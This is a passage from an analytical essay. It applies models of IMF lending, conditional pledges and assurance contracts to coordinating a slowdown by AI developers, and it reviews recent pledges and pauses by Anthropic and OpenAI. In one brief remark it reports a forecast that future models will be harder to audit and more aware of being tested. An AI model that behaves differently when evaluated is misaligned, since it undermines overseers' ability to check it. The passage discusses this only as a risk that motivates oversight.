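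*IMF's Assistance* (Brandes and Schüle, 2007) extends this model and derives formulas for the range of countries in which each of these happens. It adds an earlier IMF loan, which the IMF can leave in place or withdraw when it decides whether to lend more. It also lets private lenders learn from the IMF's decision, which I'll set aside for now.

Suppose a country owes 60 to private lenders (P) and 40 to the IMF (T). It can raise an amount f to meet withdrawals without any reform, and a further amount e by reforming. If f is negative, the country is short of money even before anyone withdraws. A private lender that withdraws gets a fraction q of what it would earn by staying and being repaid. Let q be one half, so that lenders stay if they think repayment is more likely than not. By the same equal-likelihood argument as before, the borderline country is one that can survive a share q of private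 lenders leaving. With a new IMF loan of A, it avoids default if

f + e + A ≥ qP.

Here qP is 30, so the country needs 30 from its own resources, reform and the new loan together.

The IMF won't lend without limit. If it stays and the country survives, its old loan is worth T. If it pulls out and helps another country instead, it gets qT. The model treats the new loan as a cost to the IMF, so the most it will lend is

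(1 − q)T,

or 20 in this case. A government that expects this help has to find only 10 by itself.

Finally, suppose reform can raise at most 30 before it costs the government more than avoiding default is worth. If everyone's information is very precise, there are five ranges:

| Resources without reform (f) | Reform if no new loan is possible | Reform if the IMF will lend | Effect of the new loan |
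|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | None needed | None needed | Needless |
| 10 to 30 | 30 − f | None | Replaces all reform |
| 0 to 10 | 30 − f | 10 − f | Replaces 20 of reform |
| −20 to 0 | None, and it defaults | 10 − f, and it survives | Prevents default and brings reform |
| Below −20 | None, and it defaults | None, and it defaults | Wasted |

A government with resources of 5 would have raised 25 through reform without the IMF. With the IMF's help, it raises 5 and borrows 20. It avoids default either way, so the loan only replaces reform it would have carried out itself. A government with resources of −5 would need to raise 35 to avoid default alone, which is more than it can manage, so it doesn't try. With the same loan of 20, it needs to raise only 15 and finds reform worthwhile. In the bottom row, the IMF in the model knows not to lend, but a real lender with poor information might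 lend and lose its money.

The loan is useful across a range 20 wide and creates moral hazard, by replacing reform, across a range 30 wide. I wouldn't read much into that comparison, because the 30 is the assumed limit on reform. Brandes and Schüle assumed that a government could raise as much as its entire debt through reform, which makes the range with moral hazard at least four times as wide as the useful one. They say the useful range may be "quite narrow".

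In their model, the useful range is widest when the earlier loan is of intermediate size. If total debt is 100 and q is one half, the range is 25 wide when the IMF already holds half the debt, but only 10 wide when it holds 20% or 80%. If the IMF has little at stake, it has little reason to lend more. If it already holds most of the debt, few private lenders are left who could pull out, so the country seldom needs another loan.

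Suppose private lenders watch what the IMF does and think it is far better informed than they are. In the extreme case, they ignore their own information and follow the IMF. The IMF can then stop every run on a solvent country by leaving its old loan in place. Since it never has to lend more, the prospect of a second loan creates no moral hazard. But this is a lot to expect of a signal, and lenders could also take a rescue as a sign that things are worse than they thought.

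### What IMF lending has done in practice

The record from the 1990s is mixed. *Bedfellows, Hostages, or Perfect Strangers?* (Giannini and Cottarelli, 2002) concludes that catalytic lending may be useful elsewhere but is less reliable in capital account crises, in which private investors pull their money out of a country. Corsetti and colleagues counted Mexico and Brazil as successes and Russia, Argentina and Indonesia as failures. They called South Korea a partial success, because the loan and reforms didn't bring foreign banks back until the authorities pressed the banks into extending their short-term loans. *How can the IMF catalyse private capital flows*, a 2004 Bank of England working paper, describes the results as disappointing, with private flows well below the programmes' projections.

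A handful of crises can't settle whether IMF loans bring in private lenders, and larger samples can mislead. Countries borrow from the IMF when they are already in trouble, so private money may leave at the same time for reasons unrelated to the loan. Simply comparing countries with and without IMF programmes therefore makes the programmes look worse than they are. Krahnke (2020), in *Doing more with less*, thinks this helps explain why earlier studies disagreed so much. Several found no catalytic effect, and some found a negative one. Many also measured net flows, which tend to fall during a programme anyway because most programmes aim to reduce the country's external deficit.

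Krahnke studied up to 103 countries from 1990 to 2018 and looked for variation in IMF lending that had little to do with how badly a country was doing. He predicted whether a country had a programme by combining how often it had borrowed before with how much money the IMF had available at the time. He predicted the programme's size from the IMF's limits on how much each country may borrow, which change mainly when the IMF revises its rules.

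He found that IMF lending generally attracted foreign private capital, but the effect weakened as programmes grew and turned negative above about 5% of the country's GDP. Roughly a quarter of programmes were larger than that. The reversal came mostly from a fall in foreign lending rather than in other kinds of investment.

This contradicts the model of Corsetti and colleagues, in which a larger loan always makes private lenders more willing to stay. Krahnke suggests that their model leaves out how a large IMF loan adds to private lenders' losses in a default. Such a loan makes default less likely, but because countries customarily repay the IMF first, it also leaves less for other lenders if the country does default. Corsetti and colleagues modelled an IMF that is repaid first and noticed this effect, but their equations kept private lenders' loss from a default fixed. Krahnke offers two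 other explanations. An IMF that has lent a great deal may find it hard to insist on reforms, because it needs the country to repay. And if lenders doubt that the country can pay its debts at all, a large loan paid out early gives them a chance to withdraw their money.

The drop in lending fits the explanation about repayment order best, although the other two would also reduce lending. The 5% figure depends on whether Krahnke's method separates the size of a loan from the severity of the crisis, since countries that need very large loans tend to be in the worst trouble. His literature review cites a study by Chapman, Fang, Li and Stone that raises some doubt, because it found lower interest rates on government bonds after larger IMF loans, but he questions its method. *The Catalytic Impact of IMF Lending on Official Development Assistance* (He, Johnston and Velasquez, 2024) reports that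 a later study by Maurini and Schiavone supports his conclusion that large loans drive private capital away from emerging economies.

He and colleagues applied similar methods to foreign aid in 63 low-income countries between 1990 and 2019. When IMF payments rose by 1% of GDP, aid rose by 2.7% of GDP. The average annual payment was 0.8% of GDP, which corresponds to extra aid of 2.2% of GDP, so the IMF supplied about 27% of the new money. Larger payments brought in more aid, but with diminishing returns.

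These are large effects, but the IMF can bring in aid donors more directly than it can private lenders. Before it approves a programme, its rules require enough outside finance to cover the next 12 months, so staff ask the World Bank and other donors what they plan to give. The donors' answers aren't binding, but some of the 2.7% probably reflects money the IMF had arranged in advance rather than donors gaining confidence from its loan.

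### From reform to safety work

For an AI developer, the counterpart of reform is safety work that makes a slowdown more valuable, because developers then have good evaluations and safeguards ready to work on with the extra time. This work raises θ.

Suppose one developer can do such work and share it with the rest, and is willing to raise θ by up to 3 if that gets every developer to slow down. With c = 10, the threshold is 5 without a backstop and 3 with one that covers 40% of the competitive loss. If θ starts at 1, the developer would have to raise it by 4 without the backstop. That is more than it is willing to do, so it does nothing and nobody slows down. With the backstop, it has to raise θ by only 2, so it does the work and they all slow down.

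If θ starts at 4, the same backstop is harmful. Without it, the developer would do enough safety work to raise θ by 1 and bring the others in. With it, θ is already above the threshold, so they all slow down without the developer doing that work. Under these assumptions, the backstop adds safety work when θ starts between 0 and 2 and replaces it when θ starts between 2 and 5. It isn't needed above 5 and can't help below 0.

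A sponsor could avoid some of this by paying only developers that do the safety work. The IMF's board similarly reviews a country's progress before each payment and stops paying if the programme goes off track. To do this, the sponsor would need inside access to the company, like METR's at Anthropic. It would also have to be willing to withhold the money, which would be hard if it had committed most of its budget to a single developer and needed that developer's slowdown to succeed. Krahnke suspects the IMF's largest loans have the same weakness.

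## What a pledge to pause if others pause does to the threshold

Unlike a backstop, a conditional pledge doesn't need a sponsor with enough money to make the promise believable, because a developer that signs can carry on as before if few others sign.

The trigger, m, is the share of developers that must sign before the pledge takes effect. The thresholds below come from adding the pledge to the simple model of slowing used so far. The numbers are again only illustrative, and they depend on signers keeping their word.

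### What the trigger does

Each developer looks at its own acceleration signal and now decides whether to sign the pledge. If the share signing reaches m, the signers slow and the others continue, so a signer gains θ − c(1 − l), where l is now the share that signed. If too few sign, the signers also continue and lose nothing.

A developer at the threshold still treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With a trigger of 0.4, it gives the pledge a 40% chance of failing. Otherwise between 40% and 100% of developers sign, or 70% on average, and with c = 10 the average competitive loss is 3. Signing is therefore worthwhile when θ is above 3, whereas slowing without a pledge was worthwhile only above 5. The general formula is

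θ* = c(1 − m)/2.

The pledge lowers the threshold because it spares signers the worst losses. A developer that slows alone has a competitive loss of 10, but a signer's loss can't exceed 6, which is the loss when exactly 40% of developers slow. If θ is 4 and readings are precise, nobody slows without the pledge. With it, they all sign, slow down and gain 4 each. A backstop covering 40% of the loss has the same effect.

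Signers can still end up worse off. If θ is 4 and only 45% of developers sign, the pledge takes effect and each signer loses 1.5. A trigger of 0.6 would prevent this, because at θ = 4 a developer that slows neither gains nor loses when 60% slow. A 45% turnout is unlikely in the model, where developers' readings are so precise that nearly all of them fall on the same side of the threshold. Real companies differ more than the model's developers and might insist on a higher trigger.

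This formula assumes that signing the pledge has no downside. On that assumption, the higher the trigger, the better. A trigger of 0.8 lowers the threshold to 1, and a trigger of 0.95 lowers it to 0.25.

### What signing costs

To join a pledge, a developer may have to negotiate the terms, let outsiders inspect its work and explain to investors why it might give up part of its lead. Let k be this cost of signing, which a developer pays whether or not the pledge takes effect. The threshold becomes

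θ* = c(1 − m)/2 + k/(1 − m).

The last term grows quickly as the trigger m rises, because a developer at the threshold thinks the pledge has only a 1 − m chance of taking effect. If m is 0.95, that chance is 1 in 20, so slowing has to be worth an extra 4 to justify a signing cost of 0.2.

| Trigger (m) | Threshold if signing is free | Threshold if signing costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 3.33 |
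| 0.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 4.25 |

If k is the cost of signing and c is the cost of slowing alone, the best trigger is 1 − √(2k/c), which gives a threshold of √(2ck). In this example, k is 0.2 and c is 10, so the best trigger is 0.8 and the threshold is 2. If k is 0.8 instead, the best trigger falls to 0.6 and the threshold rises to 4. Once k exceeds c/8, or 1.25 here, no trigger gets the threshold below 5, its level without a pledge.

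Even a tiny signing cost creates a second problem. The earlier argument for a single equilibrium started from developers with readings above 10, which slow whatever they expect the others to do. But no reading is high enough to make a developer *sign* regardless of what it expects, because if nobody else signs, the pledge doesn't take effect and the developer loses k. Nobody signing is therefore an equilibrium at every value of θ. Developers can still slow without a pledge, so if they all expect nobody to sign, the threshold is back at 5. The formula describes only the equilibrium in which developers use the pledge.

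### Committing whatever the others do

Suppose 40% of developers commit to slowing down regardless of what the rest do, so the share slowing can't fall below 0.4. An uncommitted developer at the threshold expects half of the other uncommitted developers to slow down, for a total of 70%, so its average loss is again 3. The threshold for uncommitted developers is therefore 3, the same as with a conditional pledge and a trigger of 0.4.

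The conditional pledge differs from an unconditional commitment below the threshold. If θ is 2, the uncommitted developers continue, and each developer that committed unconditionally loses 4. Under the conditional pledge, nobody slows down or loses anything. The loss to developers that pause while others continue is one reason people disagree about unilateral pauses.

However, the unconditional commitment doesn't depend on developers expecting one another to sign. An uncommitted developer with a reading well above 6 slows even if it expects all the other uncommitted developers to continue. This gives the argument that works inwards from extreme readings a starting point again, and the argument leads to a single threshold. Committed developers take a risk, but they rule out a useful pledge failing because nobody expected it to succeed.

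### Paying signers when the pledge fails

An assurance contract is an agreement that binds its signers only if enough people sign. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. One person's work on the dike is wasted if the others don't help finish it. Suppose the mayor announces that work will begin only if everybody agrees to help. Everybody agreeing is then an equilibrium, but so is nobody agreeing. If signing up takes effort, such as a walk to the town hall, these are the only two equilibria, and anyone who expects the others to stay at home does better to stay at home too.

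Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, pays its signers if it fails. A sponsor offers the contract to N people. If at least K sign, each signer pays a price S, and the sponsor provides something worth V to everybody. If fewer than K sign, the sponsor pays each signer a bonus F.

When everybody has to accept (K = N) and the good is worth more than its price, each person does better by accepting, whatever the others do. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), the price is $80 and the good is worth $100 to each person. Someone who accepts gains $20 if all the others accept too, and receives the bonus if the contract fails. So everybody accepts and the sponsor never pays a bonus. The bonus can be very small as long as it exceeds the cost of signing. Tabarrok compares it to deposit insurance, which can stop a bank run without paying out.

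A sponsor could add the same bonus to a pledge to slow. With a signing cost of 0.2, a bonus above 0.2 for signing a pledge that fails leaves a lone signer slightly better off than if it had stayed out, so "nobody signs" is no longer stable.

But a developer that sees no value in slowing can also sign, expect the pledge to fail and collect the bonus. Tabarrok's analysis includes this case. If the good is worth less than its price, exactly K − 1 people accept, one short of what the contract needs. They get their bonuses, and nobody else wants to join and trigger a deal that would leave them worse off. The sponsor of a failed AI pledge could likewise end up paying many signers that never intended to slow.

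Those signers risk having to slow down if enough others sign, which gives them a reason to persuade others not to. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* made a similar point about fundraising, where people with no interest in a project might pledge to get the bonus and then try to sabotage the contract. With only a handful of AI developers, keeping the pledge one signature short of the threshold would be fairly easy if everyone could see who had signed.

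A sponsor also has to know roughly how much people value the good. Tabarrok analysed a version where each person knows only their own value for it, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a large group, a profit-seeking sponsor asks for about half the people to accept, and the contract succeeds only about half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. A sponsor that cared less about profit could succeed more often. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, another LessWrong post, argues that these contracts can't raise much money when it is hard to find many people who value the good above some minimum. Developers in the slowing model are an easier case, since they all have noisy readings of the same θ, but real developers might also disagree about what slowing is worth given the same evidence.

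In *Signaling Quality* (2024), Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas show that fundraisers with strong projects are more willing to promise backers a bonus if fundraising fails, because they are less likely to have to pay it. Backers who understand this become more willing to invest. Similarly, a foundation that offered to pay signers if a pledge failed would show that it expected the pledge to succeed, provided it stood to lose real money.

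### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

Tabarrok writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses have been tested in laboratory experiments "and they work!" The experiments mostly support him, although the bonuses helped only in some conditions.

*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reports the first of these experiments. Participants decided at the same time how much to contribute to a project that needed a minimum total. If the group fell short, contributors got their money back plus a bonus of 25%, 50% or 75%. Bonuses could raise the success rate, but very large ones lowered it. That fits the theory, because a large enough bonus makes failure more attractive than the project.

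Cason and Zubrickas then made the task more like online crowdfunding in *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (2019). They put 120 students into groups of ten and privately told each student what a project was worth to them, between 20 and 100. The group had two minutes to pledge 300, and everyone could watch the total rise. When two projects were open at the same time, a 20% bonus raised the success rate from about 30% to 60%. With only one project, the bonus made no clear difference, and groups without it reached the target 58% of the time.

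Cason and Zubrickas think a bonus helps less when there is a single project with a visible running total, because that already helps people coordinate. If this carries over to AI, a bonus would be most useful when developers have several rival pledges to choose from. Getting developers to agree on one text might do as much good and cost nothing.

A later paper, *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021), tested paying the bonus only on pledges made in the first of the two minutes. The data came from 280 students, including 80 from the earlier experiment, and two projects were always open at once.

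| Bonus if the project fails | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% on all pledges | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% on pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

Both kinds of bonus raised the success rate, and the difference between their success rates could be due to chance. But the early bonus cost less, because late pledges didn't qualify for it. It also led people to pledge sooner. Halfway through, groups with the early bonus had raised 234 of the 300 on average, compared with about 165 in the other two conditions. When the bonus covered the whole two minutes, many people waited until the last seconds, and some groups then missed the target. Without any bonus, a slow start usually meant failure, because people who saw little support early on were less likely to pledge later.

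These experiments don't test what happens when some signers are insincere. Every project was worth far more to the group than it cost, and every participant gained at least 20 if it succeeded. No participant started out like a developer who is determined to race and wants the pledge to fail. The students also had little at stake, since they earned about $25 on average.

The refund alone, without a bonus, may matter less than the theory implies. In *No Refund, No Problem*, Jacobson and Spraggon (2025) ran an experiment in which contributions did some good even below the target and more good once the group reached it. Almost all groups reached it. Automatic refunds for groups that fell short raised contributions only slightly over no refunds, and refunds that people could choose afterwards performed relatively poorly. Their game resembles slowing if a partial slowdown still adds some safety.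 The slowing model has no such partial benefit to the group, because a developer that slows gets the same θ however few others join.

### When people name their own trigger

Developers may not agree on one trigger. Experimenters in Heidelberg tested a scheme that doesn't require such agreement. In *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (2015), Reischmann put 195 participants into groups of five that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, a participant could keep 10 points or invest all of them in a group project. Every point invested paid 0.6 points to each member who benefited from the project.

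In the version where everyone benefited, investing left a participant 4 points worse off, whatever the others did. Yet if all five invested, each got 30 points instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so it is a harder test than the basic slowing model, in which developers prefer to slow if the others do.

In some groups, each person chose whether to contribute. In the others, each person could say "I'll contribute if at least this many others do", and a computer picked the largest set of contributors for which every condition held. For example, if three people each required two others, one required four and the fifth refused, the first three contributed.

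Groups that could set conditions contributed significantly more, mainly in the last ten rounds. An improvement matters most in later rounds because contributions in ordinary public-goods experiments usually decline over time. The result also held when each person had a one-in-five chance of getting nothing from the project and didn't know who else was in that position.

Conditional offers don't remove the bad equilibria. If everyone refuses, nobody can change the result alone, and a group can also get stuck with only two or three contributors. Reischmann explains the better results by suggesting that people gradually try conditions that can't leave them worse off. In a group of five with three contributors, either of the other two can offer, without risk, to join if everyone else contributes. If both do, all five contribute. In the published version, *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism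 for public good provision in dynamic settings* (2018), Reischmann and Oechssler report that every stable outcome in the experiment fitted this explanation.

A more general scheme lets people choose how much to give, with offers such as "I'll give 5 if the total reaches 20". According to *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, when participants knew how much the others valued the public good, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient, meaning that no change could have made someone better off without making someone else worse off.

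Pledges can work better in small groups, because one developer's refusal can stop all the others from slowing. In the earlier variant of the slowing model, where a developer gains an extra 4 by racing when all the others slow, the threshold is 7 without a pledge. If each developer is tiny, a trigger of 0.4 lowers it only to 5.8, because the others still slow when one developer refuses to sign. But if there are five developers and the pledge needs all five, a developer that refuses can't gain the extra 4, because the others don't slow either. If it expects the other four to sign, it does better to sign whenever θ exceeds the signing cost. The drawback is that any one of the five can block the slowdown.

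### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A pledge's trigger sets how many developers must sign, but nobody knows how many must slow down to avoid a disaster. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this kind of uncertainty in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). In their experiment, groups of ten had to contribute enough to a common pool to avoid a catastrophe that would cost every member a large sum. Members could first propose a group target and announce what they would give, but these announcements weren't binding.

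In some groups, everyone knew that avoiding the catastrophe required 150 of the 200 chips the group could contribute. Most of these groups cooperated and avoided it. In other groups, the number needed could be anything from 100 to 200, and cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do made little difference.

A group just short of a known target needs every contribution. If the target could be anywhere in a wide range, one more contribution only slightly improves the odds of reaching it, so each member is tempted to hold back and hope that the others give enough. AI developers don't know how much acceleration is dangerous or how much slowing would be enough, so they are more like the groups that failed.

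A binding pledge might help, because the signers choose the trigger and know what it is. If the pledge takes effect only when 60% of developers sign, one missing signature can cancel the slowdown, even though nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg's participants couldn't make binding promises, so their result doesn't show that such a pledge would fail. But a 60% trigger guarantees only that 60% of developers will slow, which may be too few. A higher trigger would be safer, but the pledge would be less likely to take effect.

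### Triggers in treaties

Governments face the same choice when they decide how many countries must ratify a treaty before it binds anyone. The Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, needed ratification by at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. It entered into force on 4 November 2016.

Without the emissions condition, 55 small countries could have brought the agreement into force with little effect on the climate. The condition also gave large emitters more influence over the outcome. The United States and China, which together produced about 38% of emissions, brought the agreement much closer to taking effect when they joined on the same day in September 2016. An AI pledge that counted only the number of companies would have the same weakness, because a group of minor developers could trigger it. The trigger could instead depend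 on the signers' share of computing power.

The Paris Agreement doesn't show that a demanding pledge would gain signatories as quickly. Each country set its own emissions target, and the agreement has no penalty for missing it, so countries could join without putting themselves at much of a disadvantage to those that stayed out.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, requires more and has a much stricter trigger. It enters into force only after ratification by all 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors. More than 170 states have ratified it at some point, but at the end of 2023 eight of the 44, including the United States, China, India and Pakistan, had not, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification that year.

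The formula with a signing cost roughly shows why such a trigger is hard to meet. By the equal-likelihood argument, a state at the threshold would put the chance that all the others ratify at only one in 44. With a ratification cost of 0.2, it would need a benefit of 8.8 to ratify, well above the threshold of 5 without any pledge. Real states aren't equal players with noisy readings of the same danger, and some of the nine have military reasons for staying out that no trigger would change. Even so, because all 44 must ratify, any one of them can block the treaty for everyone else.

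Nuclear testing almost stopped anyway. Between mid-1998 and the end of 2023, North Korea was the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device. The five older nuclear powers had announced that they would stop testing, without waiting for the treaty to take effect. Their announcements resemble the unconditional commitment in the model, although those countries had already tested many weapons, so they gave up less by stopping than an AI developer might by slowing down.

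The European Union made both an unconditional and a conditional promise in 2007. Its leaders committed to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020 whatever other countries did. They offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The EU never judged that others had done enough, and it kept the target at 20%.

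The offer didn't say which cuts would count as comparable or adequate, so no other government could know exactly what it had to do to trigger the larger cut. It was also one-sided, because other countries hadn't promised to do more if the EU moved to 30%, and another 10 percentage points from Europe gave them little reason to accept much larger costs of their own. EU emissions in 2020 were still more than 30% below their 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic, so the EU reached the target it had made conditional on action by others.

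## The pledges AI developers have made

Many of the pledges AI developers have made leave as much unspecified as the European Union's offer did. A pledge can work as a rule only if it specifies what the developer will do, under what condition, who judges whether that condition has been met, and what happens if the developer breaks the pledge.

### Promises made before 2026

In an early example, OpenAI's Charter (2018) promised that if another safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival fitted the description, and the Charter sets no penalty for deciding that none does. The clause could help near the end of a race,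 when a leader that no longer had to worry about OpenAI overtaking it could take its time, but it does nothing for a developer that wants to slow down earlier.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) was closer to an unconditional commitment. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities got ahead of the safety measures it had set itself. Except in extreme emergencies, the promise held whatever its rivals did. Anthropic itself decided whether it had to pause.

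Over the next two years, developers made some of their commitments in these policies depend on what competitors did. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, allowing it to lower its safeguards only if it announced the change and the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

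These release clauses work in the opposite direction from a conditional pledge, because a developer holds back until a rival fails to. They limit how long a developer can be at a disadvantage for being cautious alone, but one careless competitor can release all the others from their commitments.

### From a unilateral pause to a conditional one

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026).

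Anthropic would pause alone only if it had a significant lead. In the slowing model, its lone-slowing cost would then be low, because a developer that is far ahead can stop for a while without losing its place. But Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so this condition will rarely hold unless a few months counts as a significant lead.

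Anthropic then made a conditional pledge. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a software engineer hostile to the company, describes it as a promise to slow down only if every rival did the same. In June, the blogger had called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. Requiring every rival to take part does have that weakness, but when there are only a few developers, it also stops any of them from profiting by staying out.

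In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter. Employees can pressure their employers but can't make commitments for them, so the letter isn't a pledge in the sense used here.

### Outside evaluators and OpenAI's September pause

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

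Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step, being monitored by evaluators. Amodei wrote that the second step, slowing down, needs the whole industry, and that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. He therefore put off that promise until others could join it. OpenAI soon matched the commitment on evaluators.

Admitting evaluators first and slowing down later makes sense if each developer mainly fears slowing alone. A company gives up some privacy and staff time to work with evaluators, but it would lose part of its lead by slowing down. Evaluators could also support a later agreement by telling each signer whether the others were keeping to it.

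Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly said in September that OpenAI would slow down if its rivals did. As reported, the promise leaves open which rivals count, how much they have to slow down and who decides whether they have, so nobody could use it to work out whether OpenAI was bound to do anything.

OpenAI's actions that month were less conditional than Altman's reported statement. The company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to concentrate on safety, without waiting for a rival to stop first. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they also concluded that a laboratory that slows alone can't know whether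 the others are doing the same, and used this to argue for shared standards.

By October the companies were discussing specific plans. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had described to OpenAI's employees three pacing proposals the industry had discussed. It predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get all the frontier developers to agree on one.

### A shared limit on model intelligence

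On 22 November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits on how capable their models become. They wouldn't cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

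The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next, log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over a long text the model hasn't seen. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor of a perfectly predictable text would score 0.

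Pachocki gave the scores of several OpenAI models on the company's internal code. Assuming natural logarithms, they convert into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
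| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| Not yet built | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that each of these seemingly small changes brought abilities nobody had predicted from the score. Between 0.68 and 0.70, he expects more unpredicted abilities and models that are harder to audit and more aware of being tested. He also thinks AI could bring sudden advances in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as early as 2027. He expects AI to help safety research too, but probably not fast enough for it to keep up.

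One advantage of a perplexity limit as a trigger is that a developer can measure perplexity while a model is still training, so in principle it could stop at the limit. Perplexity also reflects improvements in how efficiently developers use computing power, which a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason but isn't sure it is the right metric for pacing.

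Perplexity's weaknesses as a measure matter more for a pledge than for research. Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different test texts and training data, so a score of 0.70 at one company may not mean the same as 0.70 at another. He also acknowledges that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and keep racing by putting its effort into the later stages of training. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, so nobody knows how much capability lies between one limit and the next. As scores approach that minimum, Pachocki expects small reductions to bring larger leaps in intelligence.

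Other companies have raised some of the same doubts. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief said that scores from different laboratories aren't directly comparable. Pachocki didn't propose a value for the first limit or a date for agreeing on one.

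Publishing the scores was a concession by OpenAI, because competitors can now see where it stands. Everyone can also see part of the evidence of acceleration that was previously private to OpenAI. The company's scores improved much faster in 2026 than before. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and less to automation, though he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

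Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. They proposed that limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence should rise as safety techniques improve and people's abilities grow. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. They said the first threshold should concern whether people can still supervise what the models do. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to say the same.

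They wanted the standards to be shared so that more careful companies wouldn't be at a competitive disadvantage for slowing down alone. But OpenAI's proposed conditional pledge doesn't yet say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that crossed it, as Diario TI points out. It also gives governments no specific role. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

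### Anthropic's delay

A few hours earlier on the same day, Amodei had announced that Anthropic was already slowing part of its work. It had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model.) In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard than it could then meet.

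If Anthropic isn't satisfied by January, it will extend the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company has also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It used the extra time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that dozens of technical employees had changed jobs within the company and more than 100 others were due to follow, including leaders of capabilities work.

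The other new measure is a waiting period. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. The aim is to give people some time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

These measures are unilateral because none of them depends on what rivals do. Amodei presented them as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them without breaking a promise. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough and whether a project counts as safety or capabilities work.

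Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that nobody outside will see the day pretraining begins. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. The filing gives outsiders some reason to trust Anthropic's account of what it has done, but it doesn't oblige the company to wait any longer.

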